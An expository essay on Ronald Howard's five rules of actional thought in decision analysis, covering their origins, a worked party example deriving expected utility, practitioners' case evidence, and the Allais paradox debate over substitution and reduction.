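# Ronald Howard's Five Rules of Actional Thought

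## The five rules and where they came from

Decision analysis is the discipline of working out, formally and usually with numbers, which action a person should take when the results are uncertain. Ronald Howard (1934–2024), an engineer who spent 49 years on the Stanford faculty, named the field and developed much of its method. He based the method on five rules, which he called the "rules of actional thought", one each for probability, order, equivalence, substitution and choice. He taught that anyone who accepts all five should choose the alternative with the highest expected utility, which is roughly an average of how much the person wants each possible result, weighted by how likely it is. The derivation is short, and most objections are to the rules themselves.

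### Decisions, deals and degrees of belief

For Howard, a decision is a choice between two or more alternatives that commits resources the person cannot fully get back. An intention alone is not a decision. In an example from Howard and his co-author Ali Abbas, someone who resolves to diet makes the decision only when they don't order their usual dessert.

A decision's prospects are the futures it may lead to. A deal is a set of prospects with a probability for each, and a certain prospect is a deal with only one prospect, which has probability 1. A lottery ticket is a deal. So is leaving for the airport at noon, with perhaps a 95% chance of catching the plane and a 5% chance of missing it. People choose deals, but which prospect they get depends on chance, so a good decision can turn out badly. A traveller who allows three hours for a forty-minute drive has decided well, even if a bridge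 closes and they miss the flight.

The probabilities in a deal are the decision maker's own. In his memoir *Heckerthoughts*, Heckerman (2023), a computer scientist who wrote his doctorate under Howard, calls such a probability a degree of belief and distinguishes it from the long-run fraction of successes in repeated trials. A person can assign a probability to a thumbtack landing point up before anyone has tossed it. To find a person's probability of rain tomorrow, Heckerman imagines a wheel of fortune with part of its face shaded and adjusts the shading until rain and the wheel stopping in the shaded part seem equally likely to that person. The shaded fraction is then the probability. He concedes that hardly anyone can tell 0.601 from 0.599 this way, but the difference rarely affects a decision, and an analyst can check whether it does by varying the number.

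It is less obvious that degrees of belief should obey the arithmetic of probability. Heckerman relies here on a proof by the physicist Richard Cox. Suppose that a single number expresses a person's belief in a proposition, that the belief in "x and y" depends only on the belief in x given y and the belief in y, and that the belief in "not x" depends only on the belief in x. With some technical conditions (continuity, and no reversals of direction), the numbers must then follow two laws:

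- p(x and y) = p(x given y) × p(y)
- p(not x) = 1 − p(x)

The product law matters for what follows, because it fixes the chance of arriving at a prospect by way of two uncertain steps.

Howard thought the phrase "subjective probability" was redundant. In *Speaking of Decisions* (2004), he proposed dropping it along with several other standard terms, including "utility", which he wanted to replace with "u-value". Smith, a former student, replied in *Precise Decision Language* (2004), agreeing to drop "subjective" but objecting to "u-value" because it would mean nothing to a newcomer. Utility, the term most of the field still uses, is a number for how much a person wants a prospect. The equivalence rule below defines it exactly.

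All five rules are normative, meaning they concern how a person should decide rather than how people do decide. Heckerman drew this distinction sharply in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) because he was building diagnostic software. Programs that imitated experts also repeated the experts' mistakes under uncertainty, and he wanted a standard for correcting those mistakes. An experiment in which most people break one of Howard's rules therefore does not directly refute the rule. In 1992, Howard held that decisions need standards because, unlike the motions of planets, they are acts of will. But his norm applies only to someone who accepts the rules, so a critic who disputes the conclusion has to show that a reasonable person could reject one of them.

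### From General Electric to Stanford

The theory predates its application. Savage (2025), in *Decision Analysis in the Chance Age*, traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's account of expected utility (1944). In his account, his father, Leonard Jimmie Savage, published axioms for subjective decisions in 1954, and Howard combined the two in 1966.

Howard had come to the subject from electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he earned his doctorate in 1958 and invented policy iteration, a way of finding the best long-run policy for a system that moves by chance from state to state. By 1964 he was teaching statistical decision theory to General Electric employees, according to the *Brief Biography* published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson 2026), a memoir by four of Howard's colleagues,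 recounts that a participant in an executive seminar then asked whether any of this could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard replied "Of course", and spent the night wondering how. In other accounts, the decision was about a superheater, which raises the temperature of a reactor's steam.

He needed about a year to work out how to apply the theory to problems of that size, and according to INFORMS, he announced the result at a Boston conference in 1965. Garber (2009), in *An Interview with Ronald A. Howard*, counts the 1966 paper "Decision Analysis: Applied Decision Theory" as Howard's first publication to use the term "decision analysis". Howard's Stanford University profile dates the founding of the profession to 1964, which is closer to when he did the work than to when he first published the term. He had also considered the name "decision engineering" but, according to Shachter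 and Derby's memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, rejected it because it might suggest manipulation.

By then Howard had moved to Stanford, where he became a visiting professor in 1964 and a professor in the new department of Engineering-Economic Systems in 1965. He practised decision analysis at the nearby Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation. James Matheson headed its Decision Analysis Group from 1966, with Howard as the main academic member. The group was meant to be a "teaching hospital" for the field. In one study, the group examined whether the government should seed hurricanes to weaken them.

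His view of probability had a separate source. Myron Tribus, then dean of engineering at Dartmouth, gave him a manuscript by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who wrote every probability as conditional on somebody's state of information. Howard adopted the notation, using an ampersand to stand for the information. Jaynes was a scholar of Pierre-Simon Laplace, and Howard learned French to read Laplace's *Théorie analytique des probabilités* in the original because he wanted to know exactly what Laplace meant. The rules depend on this view of probability. If a probability had to be an observed frequency, nobody could assign one for an unbuilt nuclear waste repository, and Howard's method would fail at its first step on the kind of problem that prompted it.

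### The rules one by one

Abbas and Cadenbach (2018) set out all five rules in *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design*. Their wording is a good guide because Abbas wrote the standard textbook with Howard. They state each rule in the first person, as something "I" can or should do, but the statements below use the third person. The example is someone deciding where to eat on Friday, with three prospects: dinner at a favourite restaurant, a pizza, or a sandwich from the station kiosk.

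The probability rule is that *a person can describe each alternative by the set of prospects that may follow from it, and can assign a probability to each prospect under each alternative.* Walking to the restaurant without a booking might give a 25% chance of dinner and a 75% chance of the sandwich. Abbas and Cadenbach explain this as being able to draw the whole decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chances, with all its numbers. A person who accepts the rule must assign a probability to every prospect, even when there is little evidence.

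Under the order rule, *a person can rank the prospects from most to least preferred, with ties allowed and no cycles.* Our diner prefers dinner to pizza and pizza to the sandwich, and so must prefer dinner to the sandwich. Heckerman defends the ban on cycles with a money pump. Someone who also preferred the sandwich to dinner would pay a little to swap the sandwich for pizza, then pizza for dinner, then dinner for the sandwich, and would end up with the same sandwich and less money. The ranking covers only prospects that are certain, not gambles.

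The equivalence rule introduces gambles: *given three prospects, A preferred to B and B preferred to C, a person can name a probability p at which B for certain is exactly as good as a deal giving A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.* If the diner finds a certain pizza exactly as good as a 60% chance of dinner and a 40% chance of the sandwich, then 0.6 is the preference probability of pizza. It also serves as pizza's utility on a scale where dinner is 1 and the sandwich is 0. Any positive linear rescaling works equally well; on a scale from 100 to 200, pizza would be 160. The diner must be willing to trade the pizza for the deal and the deal for the pizza. A diner who would make only the second trade has stated a bargaining position and should choose p again. The rule also excludes any prospect so good or so bad that no probability can balance it against the others, which is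 a stronger commitment than the pizza example suggests.

Under the substitution rule, *the person is indifferent between B and its stated equivalent deal wherever B appears in a decision, and may replace either with the other.* Suppose a friend is choosing where to eat, and the diner thinks pizza and the sandwich are equally likely. The diner may then replace pizza with the 60% deal. The diner arrived at 0.6 by comparing pizza directly with the deal, and must keep to that number when pizza is one possible outcome of a larger gamble, whatever the other outcomes are. Most of the controversy over expected utility concerns this step.

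The last rule is the choice rule: *between two deals that offer the same two prospects, the person should choose the one with the higher probability of the better prospect.* If telephoning for a cancelled table gives a 40% chance of dinner and walking in gives 25%, and the diner gets the sandwich otherwise, the diner should telephone. The rule sounds obvious, but it is the only one of the five that prescribes an action. The other four let the diner turn every alternative into a deal between the best and the worst prospect, in which the probability of the best is the alternative's expected utility.

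### The older axioms

Abbas and Cadenbach present the rules as restating four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms about preferences between deals. Completeness means that, given any two deals, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity means that if a person prefers deal L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is as good as M. Independence means that mixing two deals with the same third deal, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference between them.

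Heckerman's memoir reports an earlier version of Howard's argument as five properties. Heckerman had already called four of them axioms in his 1991 book. The three lists line up as follows.

| Howard's rule | von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom | Property in Heckerman's version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | none: the axioms take probabilities, and their multiplication, as given | decomposability |
| Order | completeness and transitivity, for certain prospects only | orderability |
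| Equivalence | continuity, for certain prospects only | continuity |
| Substitution | independence, for things the person holds equal | substitutability |
| Choice | none of its own: it follows from independence | monotonicity |

Howard's order rule assumes much less than von Neumann and Morgenstern do. They assume that a person can rank every pair of deals, however complicated. The order rule requires only a ranking of plain prospects, and Howard derives the ranking of deals from it and the other rules.

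The older system needs no separate axiom for the choice rule because the rule follows from independence. For example, the deals that offer a 40% and a 25% chance of dinner, with a sandwich otherwise, share a 25% chance of dinner and a 60% chance of the sandwich. The remaining 15% is dinner in the first deal and the sandwich in the second. Independence lets the diner ignore the shared parts, so the diner, who prefers dinner to the sandwich, prefers the first deal. Howard has to state the choice rule separately because his substitution rule only allows replacing a prospect with one the diner values equally, and such replacements can't establish a strict preference for one deal over another.

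In Heckerman's version, decomposability means that several chances at the same prize, spread over different branches, are worth exactly as much as one chance with the combined probability. Howard nicknamed the rule "no fun in gambling". When the friend picks the restaurant and the diner has replaced pizza with its equivalent deal, the diner has a two-step chance at dinner, with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and must treat it as a plain 30% chance. Theorists call combining the steps in this way "reduction".

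No rule in the later list has that name, but the argument still depends on the step, which the probability rule now covers. Heckerman assumes the laws of probability before he lists his properties. The later list includes probability as its first rule, along with the principle that a set of prospects and their probabilities completely describes an alternative. A 30% chance reached in two steps has the same prospects as a 30% chance reached in one and, by the product law, the same probabilities. Under this principle they are the same deal, so there is no basis for preferring one to the other. A diner who enjoys the suspense can express that preference only by including the suspense in the prospects ("dinner after an anxious half hour") and ranking them accordingly. In the caption to their diagram of the argument, Abbas and Cadenbach attribute the multiplication to the choice rule instead.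 People do the multiplication when they apply that rule, but the rule as Abbas and Cadenbach word it compares deals whose probabilities the person already has, so it can't justify multiplying them.

### Into the textbook and beyond

Howard published work on these foundations for nearly fifty years. "The Foundations of Decision Analysis" appeared in 1968 and "Decision Analysis: Perspectives on Inference, Decision, and Experimentation" in 1970. By 1998 his Stanford students had course notes subtitled "A Manuscript in Process". In *The Foundations of Decision Analysis Revisited* (2007), Howard returned to the logic for finding the best course of action and attributed the field's limited use to people's unwillingness to reason rather than to any fault in the method. He and Abbas published the textbook *Foundations of Decision Analysis* with Pearson in 2015. Chapter 8 is titled "Rules of Actional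 Thought", and the next chapter works through a single decision about a party.

In engineering design, Abbas and Cadenbach used the rules to criticise common practice in their field. A designer who minimises the maximum regret, or some other ad hoc risk score, breaks at least one of the five. A designer who values reliability, the probability that the product will not break down, in itself alongside cost also does so, though less obviously. Under the rules, the designer should put that probability on the branches of the decision tree and the money lost in a breakdown at the end of a branch. Abbas and Cadenbach also found that designers used almost exclusively two formulas for utility, one additive and one multiplicative, although the rules do not restrict its form.

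Two of Howard's doctoral students, Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, brought decision theory to artificial intelligence in the 1980s, when logic-based methods dominated the field and their work seemed "countercultural", in Matheson's word. Heckerman's Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing more than 60 lymph node diseases, came out of that work.

The rules also reached people with no professional interest in them. In 2011, a series of online posts taught the five rules to beginners, using a raffle for toy ponies as the worked example, and credited them to Howard as his "5 Rules of Actional Thought". The name was therefore in use about four years before the textbook. It probably started in Howard's classroom, though none of his earlier titles includes it.

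## The party problem: from five rules to expected utility

Kim is giving a party tomorrow and must decide today whether to hold it in the garden, on the porch or indoors. The garden would be ideal if it's sunny, but rain would ruin the party. The weather can't spoil an indoor party, but Kim would enjoy it less than a sunny one in the garden. The porch is a compromise. Her decision resembles the party problem in Howard and Abbas's textbook, and a course exercise, *IE5203 Decision Analysis Lab II*, gives enough numbers to follow the derivation of expected utility from start to finish.

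Kim gives sun a probability of 0.4 and rain 0.6. Three places and two kinds of weather make six prospects. The exercise assigns each prospect a dollar value x and converts it to a utility with the formula u(x) = (4/3)(1 − 2^(−x/50)).

| Prospect | Dollar value | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Garden, sun | 100 | 1 |
| Porch, sun | 90 | 0.95 |
| Indoors, rain | 50 | 0.67 |
| Indoors, sun | 40 | 0.57 |
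| Porch, rain | 20 | 0.32 |
| Garden, rain | 0 | 0 |

The formula is a shortcut for filling in the last column. Kim could do it without mentioning money by giving a preference probability for each of the four prospects between the best and the worst, such as 0.67 for an indoor party on a rainy day.

Kim likes the indoor party better when it rains, although the room is the same. Presumably a sunny day would remind her of the garden. The rules allow this, because a prospect is a whole future, including how Kim will feel about the weather.

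### From the rules to a number

Kim can't apply the choice rule to the alternatives as they stand, because each offers a different pair of prospects. Kim first has to use the other four rules to restate them all in terms of the same pair.

1. **Order.** Kim ranks all six prospects together. Call the best one B (the sunny garden) and the worst one W (the rainy garden). She must use this one pair throughout, not a separate best and worst for each place.
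2. **Equivalence.** Kim names the preference probability u(i) of each prospect i, measured against B and W. For B itself it is 1, and for W it is 0.
3. **Substitution.** Kim replaces every prospect in the decision tree with its equivalent deal. A rainy party on the porch becomes a 0.32 chance of B and a 0.68 chance of W. Every branch now ends in B or W.
4. **Probability.** Let p(i|a) be the probability of prospect i if Kim chooses alternative a. By the product law, the chance of reaching B by way of i is p(i|a) × u(i). Only one of these routes can happen, so their probabilities add up: the chance of B under a = Σ p(i|a) × u(i).
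5. **Choice.** Every alternative is now a deal between B and W, and Kim should take the one with the highest chance of B.

The sum in step 4 is the expected utility of a, so the derivation is complete. For Kim's party it gives:

- Garden: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40
- Porch: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.57
- Indoors: 0.4 × 0.57 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.63

Kim should hold the party indoors. Rescaling the utilities does not change this choice. Multiplying each u(i) by a positive number m and adding a constant c turns every total into m times the old total plus c, because the probabilities under each alternative sum to 1.

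Heckerman uses a simpler version of the problem, with no porch and an indoor party that is equally good in any weather. The expected utilities are 0.7 outdoors and 0.8 indoors, so the host should hold the party indoors. He points out that this decision has the same form as the question in the equivalence rule. The host is comparing a certain outcome with a gamble on sun or rain, and could find the utility of the indoor party by asking what probability of sun would make the two locations equally good. If a sunny outdoor party is the best prospect and a rainy one the worst, the host believes the probability of sun is 0.7, but it would have to be 0.8 for the outdoor party to be as good as the indoor one.

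The 2011 raffle for toy ponies applies the rules to prizes without dollar values. Each of two tickets gives one of three toys, with equal chances. The entrant's preference probabilities are 1, 0.6 and 0 for the toys on the first ticket, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for those on the second. After substitution, the entrant finds the first ticket just as good as an imaginary deal with a 16/30 chance of the favourite toy and the least liked one otherwise. The second ticket is as good as the same deal with an 18/30 chance of the favourite, so the entrant should take the second, even though it can't win the favourite toy.

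The raffle also shows why ranking the toys isn't enough to choose a ticket. Another entrant might rank them in the same order but put the second ticket's toys at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. That ticket would then be worth only 14/30, so this entrant should take the first.

### Why one party is enough

Kim is holding only one party, so the common defence of averages that relies on repetition does not apply. An insurer that sells thousands of policies can set its prices by the average claim because the good and bad years roughly cancel out.

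The derivation doesn't require the party to be repeated. Step 4 uses a sum only because Kim can reach B by more than one route, even though the sum looks like an average. Utility and expected utility are both probabilities here. The figure of 0.63 means that Kim finds an indoor party exactly as good as a single 63% chance of the sunny garden, with the rainy garden otherwise. The porch is as good as a 57% chance of the sunny garden on the same terms. To prefer the indoor party, she only has to want the better chance on one occasion.

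Ranking the parties by average dollar value would put the porch first, at $48, ahead of the indoor party at $46 and the garden at $40. The utilities put the indoor party first because Kim is averse to risk. On her utility scale, going from $0 to $50 adds 0.67, and going from $50 to $100 adds only 0.33. She would accept about $41 for certain in place of the porch party, $7 less than its average. The indoor party's value varies by only $10, so it is worth almost exactly its average to her.

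The preference probabilities already include Kim's dislike of risk, so marking the porch down for being risky would count that dislike twice. Someone who thinks the spread of outcomes deserves its own weight has to reject one of the rules, usually substitution.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preference as a comparative attitude, and Kim's 0.67 represents one comparison, between a rainy evening indoors and a gamble on the garden. The number doesn't measure pleasure either, so it doesn't imply that she would enjoy the evening two-thirds as much as a sunny garden party, or more than a guest whose number is 0.5 would.

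### What Kim has to supply

The rules rank only the alternatives on Kim's list. If she never thinks of hiring a tent, she won't find that option by applying the rules. She has also framed the problem as where to hold tomorrow's party, when she might do better to ask whether to postpone it. The textbook reflects this, with one of its forty chapters on the rules and separate chapters on clarifying values, finding possibilities, encoding probabilities and framing a decision, according to Pearson's chapter list.

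Kim also has to supply the numbers, although they may not need to be exact. With her preferences fixed, the indoor party is best if the chance of sun is below about 0.47, the porch is best from there to about 0.87, and the garden is best above that. If she is unsure whether the chance is 0.35 or 0.45, she doesn't need to decide, because the indoor party is best either way.

She can also work out what better information is worth. With a perfect forecast, she would hold the party in the garden if it were sunny and in the house if it rained, which has an expected utility of 0.80. She values that as much as a certain $66, compared with $46 without the forecast, so she should pay up to about $20 for it. In the exercise, she can also buy a $12 rain detector that is right 80% of the time in both sun and rain. It is worth only about $9 to her, so she should decline.

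### The rules in practice

Enthusiasts make large claims for this method. Heckerman thinks just about anyone can use it to make better decisions. The consulting firm SDG's web page *The 5 Rules of Actional Thought* promotes the rules as equally effective for everyday choices and large strategic ones, but offers no evidence. The limited evidence available comes mostly from analysts' accounts of their own work.

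The broadest collection is in *Decision Theory as Practice*, by Cabantous, Gond and Johnson-Cramer (2010). They started from a list of 172 case reports published between 1970 and 2001 and coded the 58 from the journal *Interfaces*. They also interviewed ten analysts who had written 15 of the reports. The analysts worked in three stages. They first turned a messy situation into a decision with a definite set of alternatives, then obtained numbers for it, and finally calculated. Kim's exercise starts near the end of the second stage.

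Most of the negotiation happened in the first two stages. At the biotechnology company Amgen, a team narrowed about 10,000 possible ways of developing a product to eight strategies. At Amoco, an oil company, analysts built a model out of construction toys, and managers stood around it and agreed on a number for each wooden node. Cabantous and colleagues found that the probabilities and utilities the theory requires generally don't exist in an organisation until an analyst draws them out of people, and that analysts have to start almost afresh with each client. They compare the work to street theatre, in which performers must find a stage and an audience every time.

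These reports are good evidence of what analysts do but weak evidence that their work helps, because the analysts wrote them for their colleagues and failures are probably seldom published. One of the few published failures was a project in China, where the officials seem to have expected a computer program that would produce the best decision.

In *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (2012), Rex Brown is much more pessimistic. He had spent some 50 years applying decision theory for governments, companies and private individuals, and concluded that, with some significant exceptions, formal models had rarely brought people closer to their ideal choice than unaided judgment did. An ideal choice, for Brown, makes the best use of everything in a person's mind. He also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who tried to introduce decision analysis at Israel's foreign ministry in the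 1970s and called the result an "abject failure".

Brown's decision about his own hip shows what can go wrong. In 1989, aged 55, he had to choose between replacing an arthritic hip at once and waiting about ten years. On an illustrative scale, he scored surgery at 90 if it lasted and 50 if he needed a second operation, and waiting at 60. With a 40% chance of a second operation, surgery's expected score is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. Elsewhere in the essay he calculates the chance as 18%, but surgery scores higher than waiting as long as the chance is below 75%.

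He had the operation. Two months later he went to a high-impact aerobics class, against his surgeon's advice and his own intention, and dislodged the new joint. He still limped twenty years later. He blames wishful thinking for his unrealistic forecast that he would avoid jolts. The model also misdescribed the option of waiting by treating it as a fixed ten-year delay, although he could have reconsidered at any time. Correcting this strengthened the case for waiting, but not enough to change the answer. The arithmetic was sound, and the operation may well have been the right choice.

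Leaving out something the decision maker values can do as much damage. In 1961, a vice-president of Stanley Tools gave Brown economic criteria for locating a new regional headquarters. Using a model built on those criteria, Brown recommended southern Germany. The vice-president chose Geneva, which had an international school for his children.

Brown presents all this as personal experience, not science, and nobody can check his verdict because an ideal choice can't be observed. Still, his low opinion of these models carries some weight because he made his living from them. He does think that training in the theory improves informal judgment, and that a model helps when a decision depends on a question of degree. He and his daughter used a simple one to decide whether she should have her twins by caesarean section. He also repeats a rule of thumb, attributed to Howard, that it is worth spending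 about 1% of what is at stake on improving a decision, which would be a dollar for Kim's party.

Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, draws on a career of similar length and is more hopeful, partly because he wants a model only to be "requisite", meaning good enough to resolve the problem at hand. In his first published case, a British manufacturer's best-selling product had nearly killed a user, but through 11 months of presentations the board had refused to change the design. Phillips built a decision tree with 50 paths, and it favoured a new product. When directors disputed the probabilities and profits, he put their numbers into the model. The old design would have come out ahead only if three of the changes were combined, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new product at that meeting without agreeing on the inputs.

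In another of Phillips's cases, Robb Wilmot, who ran the computer maker International Computers Ltd, was deciding how to spend £200 million on alternatives to mainframes. He changed one judgment in the model, disliked the result, went back and tried others, and then said he knew what to do. Phillips never learned what Wilmot decided.

In Howard's derivation the inputs determine the choice, but Wilmot revised his inputs after seeing the result. The rules permit this. An unwelcome result shows that a person's numbers conflict with their intuition, and as Brown observes, the theory can't determine which to revise. But a client who keeps adjusting the numbers may just be fitting the model to the choice he already wanted. Phillips reports satisfied clients, but he has no comparable boards that decided without a model, so his cases can't show how often this happens.

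### Coherent but wrong

Wang (2012), in *On Rational Decision with Subjective Probability in Design*, argues that a person who has perfectly consistent inputs and follows all five rules can still produce bad engineering. He imagines an engineer who designs a solar power plant while almost certain that tomorrow's sunrise will be the last. The engineer's beliefs and preferences may be coherent, meaning that they fit together as the theory requires, but the plant is unlikely to make sense. In his second example, an extremist hides his true preferences and steers his colleagues' votes towards an unsafe bridge. Wang adds that a large project has hundreds or thousands of decision makers, and that the design isn't guaranteed to be rational even if each of them is coherent.

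Decision analysts can accept much of this. Brown himself calls coherence necessary but not sufficient for an ideal choice, because many different sets of judgments are coherent. The ideal set is the one that best fits everything in the person's mind. For matters of fact, he suggests starting from some early belief and updating it on everything the person learns. He expects the evidence to outweigh any plausible starting point.

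That reply works only if the starting belief is plausible. If the solar engineer has always believed that the sun would fail on one particular date, every sunrise before then is what the engineer expected and gives no reason to revise the belief. To call the belief unreasonable, an analyst needs a standard for beliefs that the five rules don't contain.

On large projects, Wang has support from Heckerman, who works in the field and agrees that a group, unlike an individual, has no single set of beliefs and preferences from which to derive a best decision. Phillips's directors avoided the problem because the same option came out best on everyone's numbers, which won't always happen.

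The extremist's bridge raises a question of values, and Brown concedes the most on this point. One of his adolescent students was deciding whether to become a drug dealer. The boy wanted to get rich fast and didn't care whose lives he ruined, and the analysis indicated that, to be consistent, he should do it. The same rules would help a saboteur choose the most effective sabotage. Wang is therefore right that coherent decisions aren't enough to make a design rational. But his argument doesn't weaken Abbas and Cadenbach's criticism of designers who break the rules, because that criticism requires only that coherence be necessary.

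## The Allais choices: does the substitution rule bind?

At a colloquium in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais clashed with Leonard Jimmie Savage over whether a rational person has to obey axioms like these. Allais's best-known challenge is a pair of choices. He used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs; *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson, 2020) states the choices in dollars. The first is between $1 million for certain (Gamble 1) and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (Gamble 2). The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million (Gamble 3) and a 10% chance of $5 million (Gamble 4). Gambles 3 and 4 pay nothing otherwise.

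Many people take Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4. Each choice makes sense by itself. Gamble 1 removes any risk of winning nothing. In the second choice, they will probably win nothing whichever gamble they take, and a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower seems a small drawback when the prize is five times as large.

But no expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer both. Let nothing have utility 0, $5 million utility 1 and $1 million utility u.

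- Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires u > 0.10 + 0.89u, so u must be above 10/11.
- Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.10 > 0.11u, so u must be below 10/11.

Risk aversion can't explain the pattern, because u already reflects it. A cautious person with u = 0.95 should take Gambles 1 and 3, and a bolder one with u = 0.8 should take Gambles 2 and 4.

The conflict is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles every gamble.

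| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person takes. On the other eleven tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage himself at first preferred Gambles 1 and 4. After arranging the gambles by ticket, he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and regarded the switch as correcting an error.

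### How common the pattern is

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, put a smaller version to 72 people, with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. In the first choice, 82% preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. In all, 61% had both preferences.

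That figure is probably higher than usual. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and found that the pattern depends heavily on the experiment's design. It tends to appear when the prizes are large but hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter lists each gamble's probabilities instead of presenting the gamble in stages. Kahneman and Tversky's version fits this description well. Other designs tend to produce the reverse pattern, Gambles 2 and 3, which also violates expected utility.

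So people don't have a stable taste for certainty. This weakens the case for rewriting the norm to fit the majority's choice, since that choice changes with the wording. But it doesn't settle whether a person who has thought about the choices and still wants Gambles 1 and 4 is making a mistake.

### Giving up substitution or giving up reduction

Let D be a deal with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and nothing otherwise. An 11% chance of D is a 10% chance of $5 million, because 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. In both of Allais's choices, then, the person picks either $1 million or D and has an 11% chance of receiving it. With the other 89% chance, they receive $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

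A person can keep the Allais choices by rejecting the substitution rule. Under that rule, someone who finds $1 million as good as a 95% chance of $5 million must accept that chance in place of the million wherever the million appears. They can reply that the million is worth that much only when it is certain, and less when it is an unlikely prize.

The other way is to accept substitution and reject reduction. Such a person prefers $1 million to D, and also prefers an 11% chance of $1 million to an 11% chance of D. They can still choose Gamble 4, because they don't regard its one-step 10% chance of $5 million as equivalent to an 11% chance of D, which takes two steps.

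Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, showed that reduction and independence for two-stage deals, together with continuity, imply expected utility. Reduction or independence alone is compatible with any preferences among one-step deals, so dropping either one is enough to allow the Allais choices. Segal also reports evidence that people tend to violate reduction while seeming to respect independence. That fits the reanalysis by Blavatskyy and colleagues, in which the Allais pattern depended partly on whether people saw the gambles in stages.

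Some theorists have therefore moved the argument away from independence. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests refocusing the Paris dispute on transitivity and reduction. *Utility Theories* (1992), a collection edited by Edwards, has a chapter titled "The Independence Axiom Versus the Reduction Axiom: Must We Have Both?" Howard does need both, because Kim couldn't replace a rainy porch party with a gamble on the garden without substitution, or add up the routes to a sunny garden without reduction.

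Reduction seems harder to give up as a norm than substitution. Someone who rejects reduction might pay to have a raffle drawn in one round instead of two, although every ticket has the same chance of every prize either way. To reject substitution, someone only has to think that a prize can matter more when it is guaranteed, which is why the more serious critics start with substitution.

A person can also choose Gambles 1 and 4 without breaking any rule. Someone who draws ticket 1 in Gamble 2 has turned down a certain million and got nothing, and may feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from Gamble 4. Since a prospect is a whole future, these two outcomes are different prospects. Suppose u is 0.9 and getting nothing with regret has a utility of −0.2. Gamble 2 is then worth 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.899, slightly less than the certain million (0.9), while Gamble 4 is worth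 slightly more than Gamble 3 (0.100 against 0.099).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by the philosopher John Broome about apparent cycles of preference. If the context changes how an option strikes a person, the description of the option should include the change. But a person could then excuse any violation by inventing a feeling to explain it. An analyst should at least ask how much the client would pay to avoid the regret, and check that the amount is consistent with the client's choices.

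### Howard's defence and the Santa Cruz votes

Howard based his defence on the distinction between normative and descriptive. In *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988), he called this distinction central and wanted to maintain it against "attempts to compromise". The computer scientist Jessica Hullman makes the same defence in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025). She sees decision theory as a logic of consistent choice and a benchmark for studying how people depart from it, so she thinks critics who cite the Allais results against it have confused its normative and descriptive uses.

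This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a 61% majority refutes the theory, but it doesn't address Allais's view that his choices were reasonable.

Howard had met someone who held that kind of view. *In Praise of the Old Time Religion* (Howard, 1992) describes how he practised "blithely" for many years, believing that everyone agreed on the foundations. He knew that theorists were devising other axioms but didn't think anyone seriously proposed to make decisions with them. Then a prominent theorist said he would reject a commonly accepted norm of decision analysis in some of his own decisions. Howard traced his "current militancy" to that conversation.

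The theorist posed a harder problem for Howard than any experiment did, because he knowingly rejected the norm. Howard couldn't prove him wrong using rules the theorist didn't accept, and could only hope that he would change his mind, as Savage had.

In June 1989, leading decision analysts met with proponents of the newer theories at a conference in Santa Cruz, California. In two straw votes at the opening session, the participants unanimously endorsed traditional expected utility as the right normative model and unanimously agreed that people don't behave as it requires. Edwards had feared a bitter debate between theorists uninterested in what people do and psychologists uninterested in helping them decide.

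The first vote is striking because some of those present had built alternatives to expected utility. Evidently they meant these alternatives, at least then, as descriptions of behaviour. But a vote among invited specialists can't establish a norm, and later critics have defended the Allais choices as rational.

### What breaking the rules costs

Defenders of expected utility need an argument for the rules that doesn't assume them. They usually argue that people who break the rules can end up worse off by their own standards.

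The simplest version is the money pump, which Heckerman used against cyclic preferences. In *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, Manski (2008) considers a version in which Pandora pays a trader a penny for each swap around a cycle of three fruits until she is broke.

Manski agrees that Pandora is behaving stupidly but blames her poor memory and lack of foresight. She treats each trade as if it were the only one. If she recognised the sequence, she would see that she was making a single choice among possible series of trades, and could decline to start.

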